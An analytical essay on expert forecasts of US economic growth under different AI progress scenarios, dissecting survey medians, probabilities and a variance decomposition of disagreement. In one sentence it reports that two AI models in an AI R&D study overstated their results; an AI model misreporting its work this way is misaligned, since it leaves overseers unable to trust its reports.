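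A stricter measure is the time horizon at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on METR's benchmark the horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then and continues to, it passed eight hours around October 2026 and will reach 40 hours in about June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but it is much faster than LEAP members expected in the spring. The median expert then gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028.

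Even an AI with a 40-hour time horizon at 80% reliability would fail at one in five five-day jobs, which falls short of completing "almost all" of them. The moderate threshold for software therefore looks close but not clearly met. The rapid scenario requires AI to match or beat every freelance software engineer and every customer service agent, paralegal and administrative worker. METR's tasks provide little evidence about the last three occupations.

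### Mathematics and other research

AI has moved further in mathematics than in any other part of research. In the slow scenario, AI reviews literature well but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that three of the manuscripts were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

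In mathematics, at least, AI is well beyond the slow scenario. Its progress on hundreds of problems in a single release resembles the pace of research in the rapid scenario.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. Most of the examples in the scenarios, however, come from sciences that depend on experiments. In the moderate scenario, AI runs laboratories and quickly improves solar cells, and in the rapid one it designs cancer cures for individual patients.

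There are early signs of the former. EconoTimes reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI systems are increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely without supervision, and that some medicines developed substantially with AI are already in trials. But running a laboratory also requires choosing experiments, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to try next. Clark's examples don't show that AI can do all of this quickly, and a medicine in a trial may still fail.

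AI has had trouble with open-ended research even in the study of AI itself, which has the advantage that experiments run on computers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

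Both studies cover few cases and use models that are no longer the newest, but they suggest that doing difficult technical work and doing independent research are different abilities. AI that can solve a hard problem it is given may be much worse at working out what is worth trying. The rapid scenario requires both abilities in more than one science.

### Robots

The rapid scenario seems hardest to reach by 2030 in robotics. It requires robots that can do chores and fix plumbing better than most people, in any home in the world. Even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and loading the dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help.

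*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an online critique, argues that this lowest scenario is already optimistic. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for bullish forecasts about AI and robotics, who expected a general-purpose humanoid robot for household chores to arrive around 2035. The comparison is not quite fair, because a robot that handles chores in general is harder to build than one that slowly loads some dishwashers. Jonas's forecast better fits the moderate scenario, in which robots do these jobs in any American home as fast as most people. If he is right, robots will reach the moderate threshold about five years late and the rapid one even later.

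The critique also points out that respondents had no option below the slow scenario, so the 38.6% that economists gave the slow scenario must include outcomes in which AI falls short of it. Progress in 2026 has made this problem largely irrelevant for software and mathematics, but it may still matter for robots.

Progress has been so uneven that, if the pattern lasted until 2030, reasonable experts could choose either the rapid or the moderate scenario as the better overall match. After the events of 2026, a forecaster should probably raise her probability of the rapid scenario, but by less than the results in software and mathematics alone would justify, because she has to account for robotics too. She would also need to decide how much of the economic effect depends on robots, since AI that does only cognitive work could affect growth quite differently from AI that can build houses and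 repair pipes as well.

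## How much growth do forecasters expect in each scenario?

In every group, the typical respondent expects rapid AI progress to make the US economy grow only about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year faster than slow progress would. The table shows the forecasts Karger and colleagues collected for annualised real GDP growth in 2025–2029. Each figure is a group's median forecast, with the group's median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets.

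| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 2.5% (1.2–4.4%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) |
| General public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.4% (1.0–3.9%) |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent average of 2.39%, but it includes a contribution from AI. They expect growth to fall to 2.0% if AI progresses slowly, so they are counting on AI for at least half a percentage point. AI's full contribution is probably larger, because even the slow scenario includes AI that does useful work.

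Growth of 3.3% a year would be good by recent standards, but not rapid. Karger and colleagues note that the United States last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001. After five years at 3.3%, the economy would be about 6.5% larger than after five years at 2.0%. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most tasks, the typical economist sees a 10% chance that growth would fall below 1.2%, and a 10% chance that it would exceed 5.5%.

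The groups' medians for the rapid scenario are too close to rank with confidence. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 3.9% for the economists' median and 3.2% to 5.0% for the AI experts' median. Individual forecasts vary more, with the middle half of economists giving medians between 2.9% and 4.5%, and the middle half of AI experts between 3.0% and 6.0%. The share of people whose central forecast was growth of at least 5% was 23% among economists, 28% among the public, 29% among superforecasters and 36% among AI experts.

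The productivity forecasts follow the same pattern. For 2025–2029, the median economist expects labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate and 3.2% in the rapid. The forecasts for total factor productivity (TFP) are 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0%. TFP has recently grown by 0.97% a year, so rapid AI progress would roughly double its growth. The extra percentage point is more than the 0.65 points that information technology added in the late 1990s, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. Labour productivity would gain more than TFP partly because AI needs heavy investment in data centres, chips and power plants.

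The groups' forecasts differ more for 2045–2049. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year (1.0–7.0% from the 10th to the 90th percentile), the median superforecaster 4.0%, the median member of the public 4.5% and the median AI expert 5.3% (2.3–9.3%). About a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more. Even in the moderate scenario, AI experts expect 4.0%, which is more than economists expect in the rapid one. Without assuming a particular scenario, AI experts forecast 3.0%, while economists still forecast 2.5%. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario rises little over the extra 20 years because, although they expect labour productivity growth to increase from 3.2% to 4.0%, they also expect only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, compared with about 62% now.

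Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that experts expect growth of around 4% with rapid AI progress. This matches the median forecast for 2045–2049 among economists and AI experts combined (4.0%). Their median for 2025–2029 is 3.5%.

### What LEAP members expect

The table of LEAP's forecasts has an extra column for growth in the late 2040s. It also includes 51 computer scientists, a group the main survey didn't have.

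| LEAP group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional | Rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.0% (1.5–6.1%) | 2.5% (0.6–5.0%) | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% (1.9–6.9%) | 2.5% (0.5–5.1%) | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% (2.5–8.4%) | 3.0% (1.0–5.8%) | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.5% (1.2–6.0%) | 2.5% (1.0–4.4%) | 3.4% |
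| General public | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% (1.6–6.6%) | 2.5% (0.5–5.2%) | 5.0% |

For 2025–2029, every comparable median is within 0.3 percentage points of the main survey's. But LEAP members were less sure of their unconditional forecasts. The economists' range, for example, is 0.6–5.0% instead of 1.0–4.0%.

The computer scientists stand out by expecting 5.0% growth in the rapid scenario, two percentage points more than LEAP's economists. A quarter of them expect at least 9.3%. Greater confidence about AI doesn't explain the gap, since their median probability for the rapid scenario was 15%, lower than the economists' 20%. The 5.0% is imprecise because the group has only 51 people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that computer scientists and economists draw different conclusions from the same description of AI.

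In a later LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters associated rapid AI progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies. That is a larger proportional increase than in the main survey, where the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario is about 1.7 times their median for the slow one. In percentage points, the increases may be similar, because advanced economies as a group usually grow more slowly than the United States. A doubling from 1.5% to 3%, for example, would add 1.5 points, slightly more than the 1.3 points that economists expect for the United States.

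Some individual forecasts are far above the medians. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, a LEAP respondent, predicted that the US economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 258 times as large after 20 years. The blogger's 10th percentile was 11% a year, higher than almost any group's 90th percentile, and the 90th was 85%.

### Why the overall forecast is only 2.5%

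Economists give a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their overall growth forecast hardly differs from the recent average. Karger and colleagues describe this as an apparent tension. The numbers turn out to be consistent if one multiplies the economists' median for each scenario by the average probability they gave it:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.47%.

Most of the 61% belongs to the moderate scenario, in which economists expect only slightly more growth than today. The rapid scenario adds little to the weighted average because they consider it unlikely and expect growth only 0.7 percentage points higher than in the moderate one. If they raised its probability to 50% and reduced the other two in proportion, the average would increase to just 2.8%. If they were certain of rapid AI progress, they would still forecast only 3.3%, unless they also changed their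 minds about how it would affect growth.

This is only a rough check, because the figures are medians. The same calculation gives 2.6% for superforecasters and the public, also close to their unconditional forecasts. For AI experts it gives about 2.85%, compared with their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. Chance could explain the gap, because the confidence interval for their unconditional median extends from 2.4% to 3.0%. Or some of them may have written down a familiar growth rate for the unconditional forecast and thought hard about AI only when they reached the scenarios.

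Some individual answers are harder to reconcile. One economist forecast 2% growth in the slow scenario, 3% in the moderate and 4% in the rapid, and 3.5% overall. Those forecasts average 3.5% only if the rapid scenario has a probability of at least 50%, but the economist wrote of putting only "some weight" on it. The survey's consistency checks would not have flagged this answer, because 3.5% lies between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts.

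### The chance of growth above 5%

A forecaster can expect 2.5% growth and still see a real chance of 5% growth. The pooled distributions, which include forecasts from the minority who expect high growth, help estimate the chance that economists as a group assign to it.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled distribution for annual growth has a median of 3.4%, with half of the probability between 2.3% and 4.7%. The unconditional distribution, which doesn't assume any particular scenario, has a median of 2.5%, with half of the probability between 1.6% and 3.4%. The two overlap so much that an economist who learned in 2030 that growth had averaged 3% a year could not tell from that alone whether AI had progressed rapidly.

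The overlap is large because the distributions are wide. Karger and colleagues report a standard deviation (the typical distance of an outcome from the mean) of 1.36 percentage points in the combined slow/moderate scenario and 1.98 points in the rapid scenario. Economists expect growth to be about one point higher in the rapid scenario, but they are also considerably less certain about it.

The slow/moderate distribution is an inference, since respondents gave no 10th or 90th percentiles for those scenarios. The authors worked out what it would have to be for each person's other answers to fit together. The same reasoning gives a rough mean for the group. If growth averages 2.5% overall and 3.4% in the rapid scenario, then in the remaining 86% of cases it must average

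(2.5% − 0.14 × 3.4%) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.4%.

The inference failed for some respondents. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a high probability and is very unsure about growth in it cannot also be very sure about growth overall. For 2025–2029, the authors had to drop 7% of economists and 22% of AI experts from this part of the analysis because of such contradictions.

The bottom row of the next table is our own approximation from these survey results. It assumes that growth in each case is normally distributed.

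| | Slow/moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Standard deviation | 1.36 points | 1.98 points |
| Distance from the mean to 5% | 1.9 standard deviations | 0.8 standard deviations |
| Probability of growth above 5% | 2.8% | 21% |

Weighting the two probabilities by the economists' 14% for the rapid scenario gives

0.86 × 0.028 + 0.14 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

More than half of the chance of growth above 5% comes from the rapid scenario, although economists consider that scenario unlikely. If they gave it a 50% probability, the chance of growth above 5% would rise to about 12%, but the average growth forecast would rise only from 2.5% to 2.8%. Beliefs about AI progress therefore affect the chance of unusually high growth much more than they affect the average forecast.

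The 5% estimate is probably slightly too low. In the published unconditional distribution, growth has a 10% chance of exceeding 4.56%, while the approximation gives about 9%. The true chance of growth above 5% must be less than 10%, and 6% or 7% would be a reasonable guess.

The 21% for the rapid scenario is an average of very different opinions. The 23% of economists whose central forecast is growth of 5% or more must each see at least a 50% chance of reaching that rate. The typical economist, whose median forecast is 3.3% and 90th percentile is 5.5%, sees only about a 16% chance.

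The economy grew by 2.0% in 2025, the first year of the forecast period, so it would need to grow by about 5.8% a year from 2026 to 2029 to average 5% over the period. If growth in 2026 is also 2%, the remaining three years would have to average about 7%. Respondents already knew much of the data for 2025 when they answered, but not for 2026. Unless growth in 2026 is exceptionally high, a forecaster should now consider an average above 5% less likely than when she answered, even if she has become more optimistic about growth at the end of the decade.

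### Growth above 10%

The normal approximation understates the probability of double-digit growth. A normal distribution with a mean of 3.4% and a standard deviation of 1.98 points puts the probability of growth above 10% at about 0.04%, or one in 2,300. The economists' pooled distribution for the rapid scenario puts it at 1.5%, about 35 times as high. The next table shows the probability of growth above 10% in the rapid scenario for all four groups.

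| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.0% | 7.4% |

In a normal distribution, probabilities shrink extremely fast far from the mean. But the pooled distribution includes a few curves centred on high growth. These account for almost all of the chance of growth above 10%, though they hardly affect the chance of growth above 5%, to which many economists contribute. Using a single curve for the whole group loses their effect.

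The same problem can arise within one person's forecast, because Karger and colleagues fit a normal distribution to each respondent's percentiles. The instructions told respondents to enter −100% if human economic activity might cease. One economist entered −100% as the 10th percentile for 2045–2049, to represent a catastrophe, and 20% as the 90th, to represent "material utopia for all". A normal distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, so it cannot represent this belief. The problem is milder for less extreme forecasts. Someone who expects 3% growth but sees a small chance of 20% may still give a 90th percentile of 6%, and the normal distribution fitted to those answers will make 20% practically impossible.

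If economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and double-digit growth within it a 1.5% chance, their overall chance of double-digit growth in 2025–2029 should be at least 0.14 × 1.5%, or about 0.2%. In the published unconditional distribution, it rounds to 0.0%. Both numbers are tiny, but the difference suggests that the percentiles people give for overall growth leave out some of the extreme outcomes they consider possible when they think about rapid AI progress directly. For AI experts, the same multiplication gives about 0.6%.

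The survey counts any growth above 10% as exactly 10%, which also hides some of the uncertainty. This cap makes the standard deviations smaller, especially for AI experts in 2045–2049, whose pooled 90th percentile in the rapid scenario is at the cap. It doesn't affect the table's probabilities of growth above 10%, because a forecast of 40% counts as above 10% with or without the cap. But those probabilities don't distinguish growth of 11% from explosive growth of 30%, which would have very different consequences.

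## Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts and concludes that people disagree mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues conclude from their survey that experts disagree mainly about the economy.

Each conclusion is fairly accurate about the people it describes. Most of the survey's respondents think rapid AI progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so their growth forecasts hardly depend on how likely they think such progress is. The published forecasts go as high as 30% growth a year, and the forecast of anyone who expects an effect that large depends heavily on how likely they think rapid progress is.

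### What the published forecasts assume about AI

Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ much less about AI's current economic impact, how fast it will spread, and how well its services can replace those of people than they do about AI itself. O'Neill and colleagues hold a similar view. Cunningham's notes on what each forecast assumes contain the best evidence for it.

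| Forecast | What AI takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | +0.07 points a year |
| Arnon | 23% of the tasks that AI could affect | +0.15 points a year |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale, without robots | +1.5 points a year |
| Korinek and Suh | Every task within 20 years | 18% a year in total |
| Erdil and colleagues | Most tasks within two decades | 30% a year in total |

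The lowest forecasts assume AI that hardly improves. Acemoglu starts from a 2023 estimate that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Arnon uses the same 23% and projects that AI will have raised GDP by a total of 3.7% by 2075. An effect that small, half a century from now, is hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms people at most tasks, however slowly firms adopt it.

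The low forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. According to Cunningham, economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, and the IMF group kept his three main inputs almost unchanged. If those inputs describe the AI of 2023, several forecasts are out of date for the same reason.

So the table supports Cunningham, but it can't settle whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy. The people who assume very capable AI also use different economic models from the people who don't, and no one in the table says what growth they would forecast under the other side's assumptions about AI. If Acemoglu assumed that AI will do every task by 2045, he might forecast 10% growth, or only 3%.

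Some of the forecasts in the collection differ for reasons that have little to do with future AI. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs chosen from their own reading of the research and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Moll and Imas expect an explosion in AI's capabilities but not in growth, so their dispute with Amodei is about economics.

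The range Cunningham wants to explain is also far wider than the survey's. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the extreme published forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The middle half of the surveyed economists gave central forecasts between 2.9% and 4.5% for the rapid scenario.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

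Karger and colleagues asked the same people about both AI and growth, so they can separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. They start with the variance of the pooled distribution. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean.

Sampling from the pooled distribution takes three steps: choosing a respondent I at random, drawing a scenario R (rapid or slow/moderate) according to the probability she gives each, and drawing a growth rate Y from her forecast for that scenario. The growth rate varies from one sample to the next because respondents are unsure, because they disagree, and because the scenarios differ.

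The law of total variance separates these causes. If one sorts outcomes into groups, the total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' means. With E for an average and Var for a variance, sorting by scenario gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]).

The part inside the scenarios can be sorted again, this time by respondent:

E[Var(Y | R)] = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)].

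The term E[Var(Y | R, I)] on the right is the uncertainty that remains when both the scenario and the respondent are known. The other term measures how much respondents' mean forecasts differ for the same scenario.

The same step splits the part between the scenarios:

Var(E[Y | R]) = E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

In this formula, E[Y | R] is either the pooled mean growth in the rapid scenario or the pooled mean in the slow/moderate one. These two means are the same for everyone, so respondents can differ here only in p, the probability they give the rapid scenario. If gap is the difference between the two means, the two terms simplify to gap² × the average of p(1 − p) and gap² × the variance of p.

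| Part | What it measures | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth | How unsure each respondent is about growth in a given scenario | Within scenario, within forecaster |
| Disagreement about growth | How far respondents' mean forecasts for the same scenario differ | Within scenario, between forecaster |
| Uncertainty about AI | How unsure each respondent is about which scenario will come true | Between scenario, within forecaster |
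| Disagreement about AI | How far respondents' probabilities for the rapid scenario differ | Between scenario, between forecaster |

If Cunningham is right, forecasters should disagree more about AI than about growth. Neither kind of uncertainty is evidence for or against his claim, because a forecaster can be unsure without disagreeing with anyone.

### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters who have equal weight.

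| Forecaster | Probability of rapid scenario | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise.

The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. Forecaster A considers it four times as likely as B does, so A supplies 80% of the pooled forecast for it and B supplies 20%. In the slow/moderate scenario, the shares are 40% and 60%. The pooled means are

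- rapid: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%
- slow/moderate: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.

The gap is 5.36 points, and its square is 28.7. The four parts follow:

- uncertainty about growth: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47
- disagreement about growth: 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19
- uncertainty about AI: 28.7 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 4.74
- disagreement about AI: 28.7 × 0.15² = 0.65.

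In the last line, 0.15 is the distance of each forecaster's probability from the average of 0.25. The total is 6.05, so the shares are 7.8%, 3.1%, 78% and 11%.

A and B therefore disagree more than three times as much about AI as about growth, as Cunningham would expect, so the method can support his thesis when the forecasts do.

### What the survey shows

The survey's forecasts for 2025–2029 give almost the opposite result.

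| Group | Uncertainty about growth | Disagreement about growth | Uncertainty about AI | Disagreement about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| General public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Among economists, disagreement about growth is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. But both are small compared with each forecaster's uncertainty about their own forecast, which makes up more than 80% of the variance in every group.

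Combining the economists and AI experts into one group changes the results little. The figures are then 15.5% for disagreement about growth and 0.4% for disagreement about AI. This is evidence that the two professions are not divided mainly by their expectations of AI.

For 2045–2049, disagreement about growth rises to 19.4% of the variance among economists and 31.1% among AI experts. Karger and colleagues repeated the calculation for labour force participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work), unemployment, household income and wealth concentration. Disagreement about AI stayed below 1% of the variance for every outcome, year and group.

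They find further support in the written explanations, where economists mostly discussed past growth rates, slow adoption, demographics and government policy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because respondents had to accept each scenario as given when they forecast growth in it, so they had little reason to argue about AI's capabilities in their explanations.

### Why beliefs about AI count for so little

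The formula for disagreement about AI explains the tiny percentages. The published figures for economists imply a gap of about 1.0 percentage point between the two pooled means, and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points among their probabilities for the rapid scenario. Disagreement about AI is therefore

1.0² × 0.08² ≈ 0.006,

out of a total variance of 2.23. Disagreement about growth is 0.36.

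With a gap this small, no amount of disagreement about AI could change the result. If half of the economists were certain of rapid AI progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, the variance of their probabilities would be 0.25, the highest possible value. Disagreement about AI would then come to about 0.26, still less than 0.36.

The small gap reflects what economists expect from highly capable AI, but because it is small, the survey cannot show how much beliefs about AI matter to people who expect a much larger effect. The next table shows the overall growth that four imaginary forecasters expect. All four expect 2.4% growth if AI does not progress rapidly.

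| | Rapid scenario 10% likely | Rapid scenario 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% growth if rapid | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 15% growth if rapid | 3.7% | 8.7% |

When a forecaster raises her probability of the rapid scenario from 10% to 50%, her overall growth forecast rises by only 0.4 percentage points if she expects 3.4% growth in that scenario. It rises by 5 points if she expects 15%, as some economic models predict.

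A sceptic who expects 2.5% growth and an enthusiast who expects 8.7% differ by 6.2 points. If the sceptic adopts the enthusiast's view of AI first and then his view of the economy, AI accounts for 0.4 points of the difference and the economy for 5.8. In the opposite order, AI accounts for 5.0 points and the economy for 1.2. The order matters because each belief increases the effect of the other. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single answer to whether these two disagree about AI or about the economy.

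Cunningham's collection contains many differences of this kind, and his thesis fits best for someone who already accepts that very capable AI would produce very high growth. The survey's method has the opposite bias. It multiplies every respondent's probability by the same average gap, even if that respondent expects the two scenarios to differ by 12 points.

### How much each belief changes an economist's forecast

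In their abstract, Karger and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different beliefs about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems". Their detailed results only partly support this. Of the 16.1% attributed to disagreement about growth, 10.5 points come from the slow/moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. Almost two thirds of that disagreement is therefore about growth in a world without rapid AI progress, where trade policy, immigration and ordinary recessions may matter more than AI.

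Economists disagree more about growth in the rapid scenario, where the standard deviation of their mean forecasts is about 1.0 point, compared with 0.5 in the slow/moderate scenario. But the rapid scenario carries less weight because they consider it unlikely.

The same published figures show roughly how much each belief would change an economist's overall growth forecast. Each row of the table is for an economist who is one standard deviation above average in one belief and average in the others.

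| Belief | One standard deviation | Effect on her overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 8 points | +0.08 points |
| Growth in the rapid scenario | 1.0 point | +0.13 points |
| Growth in the slow/moderate scenario | 0.5 points | +0.45 points |

Economists' overall forecasts differ mostly because they expect different growth without rapid AI progress. Their beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI still matter slightly more than their beliefs about its likelihood. The variance shares exaggerate this gap because they measure disagreement about growth within each scenario, while an overall forecast weights growth in the rapid scenario by its low probability.

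### Do believers in rapid progress expect faster growth?

In Appendix E of the paper, Karger and colleagues test this question more directly. They split the whole sample at the median probability respondents gave the rapid scenario, using the same cutoff for every group, and compare the two sides' growth forecasts. The next table gives the median forecasts for 2025–2029, with respondents above the cutoff labeled "believers" and the rest "doubters".

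| Group | Overall, doubters | Overall, believers | If rapid, doubters | If rapid, believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| General public | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

Among economists, believers in rapid AI progress expect 0.4 percentage points more growth overall than doubters, but slightly less than doubters if rapid progress happens. The two groups' ranges overlap so much that neither difference means much. Among the public, believers expect less growth overall than doubters. Views on AI are therefore a poor predictor of a respondent's growth forecast.

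The pattern is a little different for 2045–2049. Economists who believe in rapid progress expect 4.0% growth in the rapid scenario, while doubters expect 3.3%. Among AI experts, believers expect slightly less growth than doubters, 5.0% against 5.4%. Enthusiasts like the one at 8.7%, who combine a high probability of rapid progress with a very large effect on growth, do not seem to be a distinct camp within the survey.

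The appendix also compares people who expect at least 5% growth in 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario with everyone else. The two groups have very different expectations about work. In that scenario, the median economist in the fast-growth group expects labour force participation to fall to 46.6% by 2050, compared with 58.0% for other economists. For superforecasters the figures are 30% and 59%, although only ten of them are in the fast-growth group.

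The disagreement could be about economics. The fast-growth camp may expect firms to replace workers with AI, while the others expect firms to keep most of their workers and give them better tools. But the fast-growth camp may instead be imagining more capable AI. In that case, part of the disagreement about growth in the survey is a disagreement about AI.

### How far the survey's conclusion can be trusted

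Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI when they read the rapid scenario, and that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They consider the effect small because respondents who departed from the scenario texts mostly did so in the same way.

Some respondents may still have imagined AI far beyond the scenario's threshold, which they could do without contradicting the text or mentioning it in their explanations. If different ideas of AI caused half of the disagreement in the rapid scenario, disagreement about AI would rise from 0.3% to about 3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth would fall to about 13%. Disagreement about growth would still be larger, but by a factor of about four instead of about 50.

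Treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists' probabilities for the slow scenario spans 43 percentage points. Typical growth forecasts are 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress, so moving 43 points of probability from one to the other changes the overall forecast by about 0.26 points. The decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about growth, although it comes entirely from beliefs about AI.

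The paper acknowledges that dividing AI progress into a few scenarios adds noise, but says this accounts for only a small part of the variance. A rough calculation from the spread of economists' answers supports this. Separating the slow and moderate scenarios would probably shift 1% to 2% of the total variance from disagreement about growth to disagreement about AI. That is several times the published 0.3%, but far less than the share that would remain for growth.

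A more serious problem is that contradictory answers had to be dropped. An imaginary respondent, Ines, gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. Her overall forecast is 3.5%, with a 10th percentile of 1.5% and a 90th of 5.5%. For her overall forecast to be 3.5%, she must expect about 1.6% growth in the slow/moderate scenario. Her uncertainty about which scenario will happen then implies a standard deviation of at least 2.9 points for overall growth, but her percentiles imply only 1.6. No forecast for the slow/moderate scenario can reconcile the two, so her answers are dropped.

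People like Ines think that rapid progress is fairly likely and would make a big difference, so leaving them out reduces the measured disagreement about AI. The published variances show how much this matters. The rapid scenario's share of the variance within scenarios depends on its average probability, which one can therefore recover. For AI experts in 2025–2029, the calculation is

0.154 × 1.505² ÷ 1.899² ≈ 0.10.

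Here 0.154 is the rapid scenario's contribution to the total variance, 1.505 is the overall standard deviation and 1.899 is the standard deviation in the rapid scenario. These figures imply that the AI experts who remained in the analysis gave rapid progress an average probability of about 10%, compared with 16% for all AI experts. The results for this group largely leave out the people with the highest expectations of AI.

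For economists the average falls only from 14% to 13%, so their result is more reliable. Karger and colleagues also dropped 17% of superforecasters and 38% of the public for this period. (The paper's text gives a range of 11–21% for economists across all questions, but its table shows 6–16%.) They point out that a contradiction may come from the fitted curve rather than the respondent's beliefs. This is a fair defence of the respondents, but the bias remains because the analysis loses the same people either way.

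The survey also included few of the industry's extreme optimists. The paper acknowledges that its sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about AI progress. It adds that its AI experts partly represent the optimistic view, but that representation is limited because only 27 people in the survey came from AI companies.

However, including more optimists would probably not reverse the result. Suppose that 5 out of 100 respondents expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the rest expected 3%, and they disagreed about the scenario's probability about as much as the economists did. Without the survey's 10% cap on growth, disagreement about growth would rise to nearly 5 and disagreement about AI to only about 0.03, so almost all of the measured disagreement would be about economics.

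That attribution would be correct only if the optimists had the same AI in mind as everyone else. Someone who expects 30% growth may think that the economy can absorb new technology very quickly, or may be imagining millions of AI systems doing research, all far more capable than anything in the scenario. To tell these apart, a survey would have to describe AI much more capable than the rapid scenario's and ask both optimists and sceptics how fast the economy would grow with it.

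## Why do most economists expect modest growth even from highly capable AI?

In the written explanations that Karger and colleagues collected, economists most often said that such a powerful technology would raise growth only modestly because it would spread slowly and unevenly. The table lists their main reasons and what each would lower.

| Reason | Typical argument | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
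| Slow diffusion | Firms need years to redesign their work around AI and satisfy regulators | AI's effect, especially before 2030 |
| Past growth | No developed economy has sustained double-digit growth | AI's effect |
| Physical limits | Power plants, data centres, chips and robots take years to build | AI's effect |
| Ageing and lower immigration | The workforce grows more slowly or shrinks | Growth in every scenario |
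| Trade wars and climate change | They slow the economy with or without AI | Growth in every scenario |
| Unrest or catastrophe | AI could advance faster than society can adapt to it or control it | The low end of forecasts for the rapid scenario |

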